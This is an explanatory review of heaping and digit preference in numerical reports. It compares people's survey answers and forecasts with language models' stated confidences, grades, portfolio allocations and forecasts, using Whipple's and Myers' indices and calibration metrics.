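# Heaping and digit preference in numerical self-reports from language models

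## Round numbers in human answers and how they are measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a number for almost anything a user asks about, including how reliable their own answers are. A typical prompt asks for the capital of Australia and for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. A typical reply is Canberra, with a confidence of 95. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence. Over many questions, the same few values tend to recur, with 95 and 90 appearing far more often than 93 or 88.

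People also favour round numbers when they answer surveys, and demographers and survey researchers have studied the habit since the early twentieth century. They use the term heaping when a set of reports has more on certain values, usually round ones, than a smooth distribution would. Digit preference is a reporter's tendency to favour numbers with certain final digits, mostly 0 and 5. A default answer is a value that a reporter gives often and largely regardless of the case, such as 95 for almost every question. The simplest measure of heaping on a scale from 0 to 100 is the round share, the percentage of reports that are multiples of five. If all whole numbers on the scale were equally likely, the round share would be about 20%.

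People can arrive at a round number in three ways. Suppose three people each put the chance of rain tomorrow at 80%. Anna has compared two weather services and thinks the chance is about 83%, but rounds to 80 because it is easier to say. Ben gives 80 as a default answer whenever anyone asks him about rain, whatever the season. Carla thinks rain is quite likely but has no more exact belief than that, so she picks 80 as a number that fits the phrase.

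The three answers fall in the same bar of a histogram but call for different treatment. Anna's 80 is off by three points, and a better question might get her to say 83. Ben's 80 carries almost no information about tomorrow. Carla's 80 carries some, since she would have said 20 on a clear evening, but if pressed for another digit she would just make one up.

### Ages in censuses, and two indices

The oldest evidence of rounding comes from reported ages. Where many people do not know their exact birth date, a census counts too many people aged 30, 35 and 40 and too few aged 31 or 39. Economic historians have found that this age heaping correlates with illiteracy across many countries and centuries, closely enough that they use it to estimate numeracy where no school records survive.

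The American demographer George Chandler Whipple devised the usual measure. Whipple's index takes the people who report an age from 23 to 62, finds the fraction whose age ends in 0 or 5, and scales it:

W = 100 × 5 × (n₂₅ + n₃₀ + n₃₅ + … + n₆₀) / (n₂₃ + n₂₄ + n₂₅ + … + n₆₂)

Here n₂₅ is the number of people who say they are 25, and so on. Eight of the forty ages from 23 to 62 end in 0 or 5, so without heaping the fraction is about one fifth and W is about 100. If everybody reports an age ending in 0 or 5, W is 500. The limits exclude young people, who tend to know their age because of the legal minimums for voting, marriage or military service, and old people, who often overstate theirs. On the United Nations scale, a value under 105 means the data are highly accurate, 125 to 175 means they are rough, and above 175 means they are very rough.

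Whipple's index cannot detect a preference for 8 or a dislike of 4. Myers' blended index covers all ten final digits. A plain count of final digits would mislead, because populations shrink with age: a count that starts at age 10 sets 10-year-olds against 19-year-olds, and finds more zeros than nines even if everyone tells the truth. Myers' remedy is to count ten times, starting at age 10, then 11, and so on up to 19, and to add the counts up. For each final digit d, let A be the number of people aged 10 or over whose reported age ends in d, and B the same number for people aged 20 or over. Then

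T(d) = (d + 1) × A(d) + (9 − d) × B(d)

p(d) = 100 × T(d) / (T(0) + T(1) + … + T(9))

M = ½ × (|p(0) − 10| + |p(1) − 10| + … + |p(9) − 10|)

Without digit preference, every p(d) is close to 10 and M is close to 0. If all reports end in the same digit, M is 90.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town report ages from 23 to 62, and 320 of those ages end in 0 or 5. Whipple's index is 100 × 5 × 320 / 1,000 = 160, which indicates rough data. If the blended shares are 16% for the digit 0, 16% for the digit 5 and 8.5% for each of the other eight, Myers' index is ½ × (6 + 6 + 8 × 1.5) = 12. This means 12% of the blended reports would need a different final digit for all ten digits to be equally common.

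Both indices also work for numbers other than ages. On a scale from 0 to 100, Whipple's index is five times the percentage of answers ending in 0 or 5, and Myers' index needs only the share of each final digit, without blending. *Does survey mode matter?* compares phone and in-person interviews with farmers in India. Of the non-zero harvest figures the farmers reported, 64% ended in 0 or 5, which corresponds to a Whipple's index of 320. The share was nearly the same in phone and in-person interviews, so inattention on the phone does not explain it.

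Anyone who uses either index assumes that the true distribution is smooth across neighbouring values, with about as many people aged 40 as aged 39 or 41. Users of Whipple's index also assume that people heap on ages ending in 0 and 5. China's 1990 census shows how this second assumption can fail. Among Uyghurs and Kazakhs in Xinjiang, reported ages heaped strongly on multiples of five such as 35, 40 and 45. Among Han Chinese they heaped more mildly on 38, 50, 62 and 74, the ages of people born in a Year of the Dragon. Whipple's index misses most of this second pattern. Parents may have timed births for a lucky year, in which case the peaks are real and the smoothness assumption is wrong, or people may have misremembered their birth year. A demographer cannot tell which from the census alone.

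The assumption is even less reliable for probabilities. A person can correctly answer 50 for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, or 100 for a fact they are sure of. A high share of round answers is therefore weaker evidence of rounding when many honest answers are 0, 50 or 100.

Neither index distinguishes between Anna, Ben and Carla. A reporter who rounds every belief to the nearest ten and a reporter who answers 95 to every question both score 500 on Whipple's index and 90 on Myers'.

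### Chances out of 100 in household surveys

Economists began asking large samples percent-chance questions in the 1990s. *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) describes a US national telephone survey that asked people for the "percent chance (or what are the chances out of 100)" of various household incomes in the year ahead. In later work on such data, Dominitz and Manski noted that most respondents rounded to the nearest multiple of five instead of using only 0, 50 and 100, and that people used single percentage points near the ends of the scale.

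The largest body of evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. Before the questions begin, the interviewer explains that 0 means absolutely no chance and 100 means the event is absolutely sure to happen, then gives a weather example with 10 percent and 80 percent as sample answers. Respondents have therefore heard round numbers before they answer.

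Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, analysed the 2006 interviews and found strong evidence of rounding, the extent of which varied from person to person. Ying (2017) reproduced their counts in a thesis with the same title. The 6,713 people who were asked about their chance of living to 75 or beyond answered as follows.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
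|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% |
| 50 | 22.2% |
| 100 | 15.2% |
| Other multiples of ten | 37.5% |
| Multiples of five that are not multiples of ten | 14.5% |
| 1–4 or 96–99 | 0.9% |
| Any other number | 0.4% |
| No answer | 4.0% |

About four fifths of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 are not multiples of five, yet only 1.3% of respondents chose one of them. The table also shows how coarsely people round. If everyone rounded to the nearest five, the ten values 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 should attract about as many answers as the eight values 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The tens attracted more than twice as many, so a good part of the sample must have rounded to the nearest ten. The value 50 alone drew more answers than all ten of the fives together, which led Manski and Molinari to conclude that people who said 50 had rounded even more coarsely. In a European sister survey from 2006, Ying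 found a stronger preference for the tens, which outnumbered the fives almost ten to one on most questions.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the analysis to seven waves of interviews from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person, enough to study rounding as a personal habit. In each wave, they sorted respondents into seven categories by the finest kind of number they gave, from people who used only 0 and 100 to people who sometimes gave a number like 37. Between one wave and the next, 41% to 44% of respondents stayed in the same category, and about 80% stayed in the same or a neighbouring one. The second figure was still 78% when they compared 2002 with 2014. Respondents with more education or higher cognitive test scores rounded less.

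Rounding also depends on where the answer falls on the scale. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and about 5% did the reverse. For the chance of medical bills above $8,000 in the coming year, 7.1% of answers were numbers under 25 or over 75 that were not multiples of five, while less than 0.1% were such numbers in the middle of the scale. This is possibly because a single point matters more at the ends. A 2% chance is twice as large as a 1% chance, while 51% and 50% are hard to tell apart in practice. Respondents also gave 25 and 75 more often than 35, 45, 55 and 65, presumably because they think in quarters.

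Some of the round answers in these data may reflect certainty rather than rounding. When asked for the chance that they would leave any inheritance, 76% of respondents said 0 or 100. Many of them own a house or own nothing, so they have good reason to be sure. The share of round answers to that question is close to its maximum, but it is weak evidence of how people report a belief of 83%.

A questionnaire can also force respondents to round. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* asked older people in India to show their chance of reaching a given age by putting up to ten beans on a plate. It used ten beans to keep the task easy, and accepted that every answer would be a multiple of ten percent whatever the respondent believed.

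Professional training does not remove the habit of rounding, but the extent depends on the quantity. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) found that American professional economic forecasters rounded their inflation and unemployment forecasts only modestly, but clearly rounded their stated probabilities that the economy would shrink. Inflation forecasts can be compared with a published decimal figure, but no such figure exists for the probability of a decline, before or after the event.

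### What people mean by a round answer

These counts don't show why a person rounded. Manski and Molinari suggested that some respondents round to keep communication simple and others to convey that they know only part of the answer, and they proposed asking respondents directly. Dovern and Glas (2025) did this in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, using the German central bank's monthly household survey, which asks people to spread 100 percentage points over a set of ranges for next year's inflation. In July 2024, 92% of the 2,972 households in their sample used only multiples of five, and 71% used only multiples of ten. The survey then told people that they appeared to have rounded and asked for the main reason. The 2,174 households that answered gave the following reasons.

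| Main reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| The rounded values reflect my actual expectations | 41.1% |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1% |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2% |
| I wanted to save time | 6.6% |
| Not familiar with the concept of probability, or of inflation | 6.3% |
| Would have preferred not to answer | 3.6% |
| Another reason | 4.1% |

People who simplified or saved time (31%) look most like Anna, who had a finer belief than the number she gave. Many of those who were uncertain, did not know the concepts or did not want to answer (another 24%) probably had no finer belief. The largest group, households that said their 50–50 split is what they actually expect, is the hardest to classify, because they may hold exactly that belief or a coarse one that they think the round number fully expresses. The survey had no option for Ben's habit of giving the same answer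 every time, so it cannot measure defaults.

The reasons households give for rounding may also be unreliable. Dovern and Glas measured each household's uncertainty by how widely it had spread its percentage points. Households that said they rounded because they were uncertain had, on average, almost exactly the same spread as those that gave any other reason. Either people have poor insight into why they round, or they mean that they are uncertain about how to answer the question, not about inflation. Rounding itself was associated with a wider spread, but it is a weak guide to how uncertain any one household is.

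Some people answer 50 to a probability question to say "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, started from surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The answers showed a bump at 50, although hardly any sensible estimate could be that high. In two studies, they traced the bump to the open-ended question. It vanished when respondents were given a scale with explicit response options instead. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, likewise describe people who use "50" for the phrase without intending the number.

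This is the clearest human case of a round report with no finer belief behind it, and the evidence comes from an intervention, which makes it stronger than evidence from the shape of a histogram. If people had held a belief close to 50%, their answers would have stayed near 50 on the new scale. Other round numbers have the same problem. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, used questions whose format allowed a measure of how far each answer was rounded, and classed a majority of the 50s and many other multiples of ten as grossly rounded.

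People seem to give pure default answers uncommonly. In the Health and Retirement Study, only about 2% to 4% of respondents in any round used only 0, 50 and 100 across all the questions they answered, and another 2% to 3% used only 0 and 100. Even these people mostly varied their answers with the question.

Shmueli (2005), in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, argues against rounding as the explanation for heaping. The paper pooled two Israeli surveys in which about 4,500 people aged 45 to 75 rated their own health from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). The card they used had a mark for every point, but 89% gave a number ending in 0, 9% a number ending in 5 and 2% anything else. The mix changed along the scale. Of the ratings from 41 to 50, 98% were exactly 50, while of those from 91 to 100, 76% were 100, 15% were 95 and about 9% were other numbers. Shmueli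 reasoned that plain rounding to the nearest five or ten would produce the same mix everywhere, rejected that hypothesis with a statistical test, and proposed that people choose their numbers deliberately. On this view, they judge their health as a gain or loss from a reference point at 50, and one point represents a larger difference in health near the top of the scale than near the middle.

The test rules out a single fixed rounding rule for the whole scale, but not rounding itself. Giustinelli and colleagues found the same pattern, finer at the ends and coarser in the middle, in answers about probabilities, and interpreted it as people rounding to different degrees in different parts of the scale. The two accounts predict nearly the same histogram. To choose between them, a researcher would need a second measure of each person's health that is detailed enough to show whether people who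 answered 50 differed from one another.

### Whether forecasters' finer digits carry information

In forecasting, the second measure is whether the event happened. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, strongly favour multiples of five. They also seem to favour the current median of the other forecasts, even when it is not a round number, so a spike in a histogram can have a cause other than digit preference.

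The best data come from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. Multiples of ten made up 49% of the forecasts and other multiples of five 25%, for a total of 74%, equivalent to a Whipple's index of 370. Some of these round forecasts reflect certainty rather than rounding, since 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100. If the multiples of ten include those, about 68% of the other forecasts were still multiples of five.

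Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In their example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a ruler will lose power. The score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the ruler loses power and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he stays.

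They then coarsened the forecasts by dividing the scale into equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and computed how much worse the Brier score became. If the finer digits were noise, coarsening should not worsen the score. The table gives the mean increase in the score across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

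| Group | Original mean Brier score | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

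Rounding forecasts to seven equal bins made untrained people's forecasts almost no less accurate, but it made superforecasters' much less accurate. Most of the superforecasters' loss arose near the ends of the scale. A forecast of 99%, for example, becomes 93%. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.0001 to about 0.005, a fiftyfold increase, though still tiny in absolute terms. The mean loss for superforecasters was 86% in the top and bottom bins and under 2% in the middle bin. For the other forecasters, rounding sometimes improved accuracy at the extremes because it moved overconfident forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

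Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use, which they defined as the smallest number to which forecasts could be rounded without detectably reducing accuracy in a statistical test. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine points wide. The regression implies three or four bins for an ordinary forecaster of average skill. By this measure, multiples of ten are about as fine as most superforecasters need and much finer than most other people do.

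This measure probably underestimates the number of bins a person needs, though, because it depends on statistical significance. Small losses in accuracy from rounding do not show up in a small sample, so a person who made few forecasts will seem to need few bins. According to the paper, this is part of the reason that the number of questions a person answered predicted the number of bins. There is also little reason to think that people use a fixed set of bins. A forecaster whose guesses are off by ten points in either direction can still be a little more accurate when she says 63 than when she rounds to 60.

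For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues computed the share of forecasts that were not multiples of ten. After they accounted for skill, effort and training, this share did not predict how many bins the person could use. Writing numbers like 63 or 37 more often was not a sign that a person's finer distinctions carried more information. Whether a number is round is therefore poor evidence of whether the person has a finer belief.

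### Terms for scoring stated confidence

With a human respondent the reported number is usually all there is. With a language model a researcher can sometimes look at the step before it. A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a number. Before each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

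P(token t) = exp(z of t) / Σ exp(z of every token)

A token probability is the probability a model assigns to a possible next piece of text, such as a digit or number. Suppose that after the words "my confidence is" a model assigns 0.50 to "95", 0.30 to "90", 0.05 to "92" and the rest to other tokens. A program that always picks the most likely token will print 95 every time, while one that draws at random according to these probabilities will print 95 half the time and 92 one time in twenty. For models that write numbers digit by digit, the probability of 95 is the probability of a 9 multiplied by the probability of a 5 after the 9.

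Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Perfect calibration means that for every level c,

P(answer is right | stated confidence is c) = c

so that of 200 answers with a confidence of 80%, 160 are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the departures from this into one number. The analyst sorts the reports into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

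ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of reports in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right. It states 70% confidence on the other 40 and gets 28 (70%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

ECE does not measure whether the model gives higher numbers to its right answers than to its wrong ones. AUROC does (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half:

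AUROC = P(confidence of a right answer > confidence of a wrong one) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

If a model gives two right answers with confidences of 95 and 90, and two wrong ones with 90 and 70, there are four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in three pairs, and the fourth is a tie, which counts as half, so AUROC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. A model that separates right from wrong perfectly scores 1, and random confidences score about 0.5. A model that gives a confidence of 80 for every question and gets 80% of them right has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

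## Counts of what models report: confidences, grades, allocations and forecasts

### Confidence in quiz answers

Dai and Wang (2026) give the most detailed tally of verbalized confidence in *Beyond 0–100*. They put three sets of questions to six models: 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions on 57 subjects, the 1,319 grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, and 817 TruthfulQA questions that probe common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Unlike the instructions in the Health and Retirement Study, the prompt contained no sample ratings.

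The table gives averages over the three sets. Whipple's index is five times the round share.

| Model | Most common value | Top three values | Distinct values | Round share | Whipple's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% | 471 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% | 483 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% | 444 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% | 451 |
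| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% | 461 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% | 477 |

All six models score far above 175, where the worst band of the United Nations scale for census ages begins. Some of the reports of 100 may reflect real certainty, but they account for only a small part of the heaping. If we exclude every report of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% of the rest are still multiples of five ((96.5 − 68.4) / (100 − 68.4)). The same calculation for Qwen3-30B also gives 89%.

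The reports also cluster in a narrow range, with the middle 90% spanning only 7 to 12 points out of 100 for each model. Clustering near the top of the scale doesn't raise the round share much by itself. Three of the thirteen whole numbers from 88 to 100 are multiples of five, so a model that used all thirteen equally often would have a round share of 23%.

Dai and Wang had the program always pick the most likely token, which can exaggerate a mild preference. They therefore repeated the MMLU questions for two models, this time drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. The share of round numbers fell from 94.2% to 88.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 88.7% to 81.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, so most of the heaping is already in the token probabilities.

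### Inconsistencies in the published figures

Some of the paper's other numbers contradict these shares. One is entropy, a measure of how spread out the reports are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of reports on each value, and the result is in bits. A model that always gives the same number has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 101 numbers equally often has an entropy of 6.66. The paper gives 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the most common value has 68.4% of the reports and the top three have 92.1%, which leaves 7.9% for everything else. The most concentrated distribution that fits puts all of that 7.9% on a fourth value. The third value must then have at least 7.9% too, and the second gets the other 15.8%:

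H = 0.375 + 0.421 + 0.289 + 0.289 = 1.37 bits

Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17 values, not four, so its true entropy must be higher still. The printed entropies of the other five models are also below the minimum that their shares allow. Averaging over datasets does not explain this, because Gemini's figures for MMLU alone have the same problem (0.98 printed, at least 1.43 required). If Dai and Wang used natural logarithms by mistake, the figures for GPT-5.2 and the two Llama models would be possible, but those for the two Qwen models would not.

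The AUROC figures have a similar problem. According to the separate tables for each dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 76% of questions correctly on average, and 79% of those on which it reported 100. It follows that it gave 100 to about 71% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones. A right and a wrong answer that both have 100 are a tie. Even if the other 41% of wrong answers all had lower confidence than every right answer, the AUROC could not exceed

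0.41 + 0.59 × 0.71 / 2 = 0.62

The paper gives 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the ceiling is about 0.69, but the paper gives 0.74. The accuracies themselves may be wrong. On GSM8K they range from 62% to 78%, which is low for recent models on grade-school problems. The overall accuracies in the main table also don't match the averages of the three datasets.

How to interpret the 100s depends on which of these contradictory figures are right. If the accuracies are right, an answer with a confidence of 100 was only about three points more likely to be correct than Gemini's average answer, so 100 is close to a default answer. But the confidences separate right from wrong answers fairly well if the AUROC is right. Dai and Wang call the most common value a default because accuracy at that value is well below the stated confidence. However, this gap only shows overconfidence. A model whose confidence was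 finely graded but always 20 points too high would have the same gap.

The shares of each value are the paper's most reliable results. Calculating them requires only counting the values, not scoring answers, and other researchers have found similar concentrations.

### Two other counts of confidence

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories and state its confidence in each choice. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews to be labelled positive or negative, the model used only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its reports were 95. On the other three datasets, which covered product searches, question topics and finer ratings of reviews, it used 11 or 12 values. The five most common values made up 92% of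 reports on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved the same way, and both models did so with or without step-by-step reasoning.

The list of eight values does not include 80. A model that rounded finer beliefs to the nearest five should produce some 80s along with its 75s and 85s, unless all three are rare. The only value that is not a multiple of five is 98, which is near the end of the scale, where survey respondents also most often answer to the nearest single point.

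A third count shows that heaping is not universal. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, wrote LifeEval, a set of 808 questions. Each gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model must guess the age at death and state the probability, from 0 to 1, that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability for any guess, so the researchers can score each stated confidence against it.

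Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, five of which they class as reasoning models, the kind that companies market as working through a problem at length before answering. They defined the difficulty of a question as 1 minus the best achievable chance of being right. The last column of the table shows how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. The slope is about 0 for a model that lowers its confidence as much as it should on harder questions, and about 1 for a model whose confidence does not respond to difficulty.

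| Model | Type | Round share | Rise of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 18.0% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 29.0% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 48.9% | 0.19 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 69.8% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 90.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 98.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 99.5% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 100% | 0.60 |
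| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 100% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 100% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 100% | 1.00 |

The average round share is 91.4% for the chat models and 61.1% for the reasoning models, but the averages don't show most of the variation. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share is slightly below the 20% expected without digit preference, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave multiples of five almost every time.

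The last column helps to separate default answers from the other two explanations. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 have nearly the same round share. Haiku's confidence averaged 80% and did not fall as the questions got harder, as one would expect from a default answer. Sonnet 4's confidence followed difficulty fairly well, so its round numbers did depend on the case, but it is unclear whether it rounded a finer estimate or had only a coarse one. Michael and colleagues also report that the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, against 0.48 for the rest. Since no correlation can exceed 1, none of the five can be much below 0.7, including the two that almost always rounded.

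The type of question probably matters as much as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no heaping on LifeEval, while its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro gave multiples of five 96.5% of the time in Dai and Wang's quizzes. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they differ in model version, scale and prompt. But a model can calculate the chance of dying between 75 and 85 from mortality figures, and the result need not be a round number, whereas it has no such calculation for the chance that it has remembered a fact correctly. American economic forecasters show a similar contrast between their inflation forecasts and the probabilities they give for a decline.

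### Grades

Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEval*, had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a scale of 1 to 100. It favoured multiples of five, and 65 was the most common grade. They report that 65 was also the most common grade in all of their other grading experiments, across several datasets and criteria. Because the peak stayed at 65 when the essays changed, it looks like a default answer. The evidence is thin, though, because they show the distribution only as a graph, without percentages, and do not name the model that graded the essays.

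Grades can also pile up on values that are not round. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores that the study compared with other graders' scores were 3.5 or 7.5. In the full set of 150 scores, the model also used 1.5 and 5.5 a few times. The average was 5.03, and hardly any essay received a grade near it. Another grader of the same essays used values from 4 to 10.

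The model's written comments on the essays were coherent legal analyses, and the study concludes that the model sorted the essays into something like pass and fail. If so, the model resembles Carla, who has a rough idea of the chance of rain. An index that counts whole numbers or multiples of five would completely miss this grouping, just as Whipple's index misses clustering at ages that correspond to birth in the Year of the Dragon. The number of distinct values and the share of the most common ones are better measures because they do not assume which values a model reports most often.

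On short scales, the main problem can be crowding at one end. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares how models score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, spread their scores over much of the range, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions a score near 10. The larger Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, also gave a confidence of 95 to half of its quiz answers in Dai and Wang's data. A pile-up at 10 is not evidence of digit preference, because it may just reflect a high assessment of most solutions, but it does make good solutions harder to tell from bad ones.

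### Portfolio allocations

Heaping appears in investment advice, where the numbers are decisions rather than estimates. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients who differed in characteristics such as age, income, savings, debts and attitude to risk. They asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products, such as Treasury bonds, index funds and gold, in percentages that add up to 100. The prompt did not ask for round numbers, but at least 89% of each model's percentages were multiples of five, including all of GPT-4o's.

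Ross and Lo express the excess as a bias index:

b = (p₅ − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20)

Here p₅ is the fraction of allocations that are multiples of five. The bias index b is 0 if p₅ is 20%, as expected if all whole numbers were used equally, and 1 if every allocation is a multiple of five. Whipple's index equals 100 + 400 × b. The four models had bias indices from 0.87 to 1.00, or about 448 to 500 on Whipple's index.

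The rule that the percentages must add up to 100 partly explains these figures. If all but one of a client's allocations are multiples of five, the last must be too, so a model can't give just one allocation that isn't a multiple of five. Ross and Lo's 20% baseline ignores this constraint and treats each percentage as a free choice.

In a second condition, the models had to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before giving advice. The share of multiples of five fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. Web search also led all four models to spread the money more widely, but this does not explain the differences between them. Smaller holdings might be less round, since 3% and 7% are natural sizes for a small stake, yet GPT-4o's portfolios became more spread out than any other model's and its rounding hardly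 changed. GPT-5.4, the largest model, barely changed its spread even though it rounded less. The models may also have rounded less because the pages they retrieved are full of exact figures, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

An allocation has no true value that the model could have rounded. Financial advisers disagree about how much a given client should hold in shares, and 25% is as defensible as 23%. The models also used little of the information that could justify a finer number. When Ross and Lo fitted a statistical model to predict allocations to shares from the client profiles, the client's stated attitude to risk received 88% of the weight for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.4. The profiles describe that attitude with one of only four labels, from "conservative" to "aggressive". A model that chooses mainly by a four-step label has little basis for deciding between 23% and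 25%, so a round number may be as precise as its judgement allows.

### Event forecasts

Researchers could test whether the finer digits in a model's event forecasts carry information, as Friedman and colleagues did for people. But there seems to be no published count of round values in these forecasts, and the main evaluations concentrate on accuracy.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The prompt asked for a number between 0 and 100 with up to two decimal places. The forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 99.5%, with a median of 60% and a mean of 57%. Schoenegger and colleagues plot every forecast but do not count the round ones. The plot and averages show that the forecasts covered most of the scale, unlike the confidences in Dai and Wang's quizzes.

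*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise finds that models avoid the ends of the scale. It compares their forecasts with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For events that happened, models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, and Llama 4 Scout rarely came close to 100% even when the market was almost certain. The same model reported a confidence of 90 for 39% of its quiz answers.

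Some researchers evidently expect models to give round numbers in forecasts too. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests, among other prompts, an instruction to make sure predictions "do not unnecessarily favour round numbers". The instruction does not show how often models round without it.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives models up to 1,000 new forecasting questions every two weeks and publishes their forecasts, which provide the data for a proper count. Members of the public and superforecasters answer 200 of the same questions, so a researcher could compare heaping in models and people directly. The researcher would first have to remove the values that the organisers fill in when a model gives no forecast. For some questions that value is 50%, which would create a false peak there.

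Averages are no use for counting round answers. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) asked each of twelve models for five forecasts per question and scored their mean and median. If the five forecasts are 70, 70, 75, 75 and 80, the mean is 74, which hides the rounding. Copying can hide it too. The prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* included market data, and a model that repeats a market price of 63% will seem to have chosen that precise figure itself.

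### How models compare with people

The next table sets the counts for models beside those for people from surveys and forecasting tournaments.

| Reports | Multiples of five | Whipple's index |
|---|---|---|
| Older Americans: chance of living to 75 | 98.6% | 493 |
| Volunteer forecasters: world politics | 74% | 370 |
| Indian farmers: non-zero harvests | 64% | 320 |
| Six models: quiz confidence (Dai and Wang) | 88.7–96.5% | 444–483 |
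| Six chat models: LifeEval (Michael and colleagues) | 48.9–100% | 245–500 |
| Five reasoning models: LifeEval (Michael and colleagues) | 18.0–98.8% | 90–494 |
| Four models: allocations without web search (Ross and Lo) | 89–100% | 445–500 |
| GPT-5.4 family: allocations with web search (Ross and Lo) | 63–69% | 315–345 |

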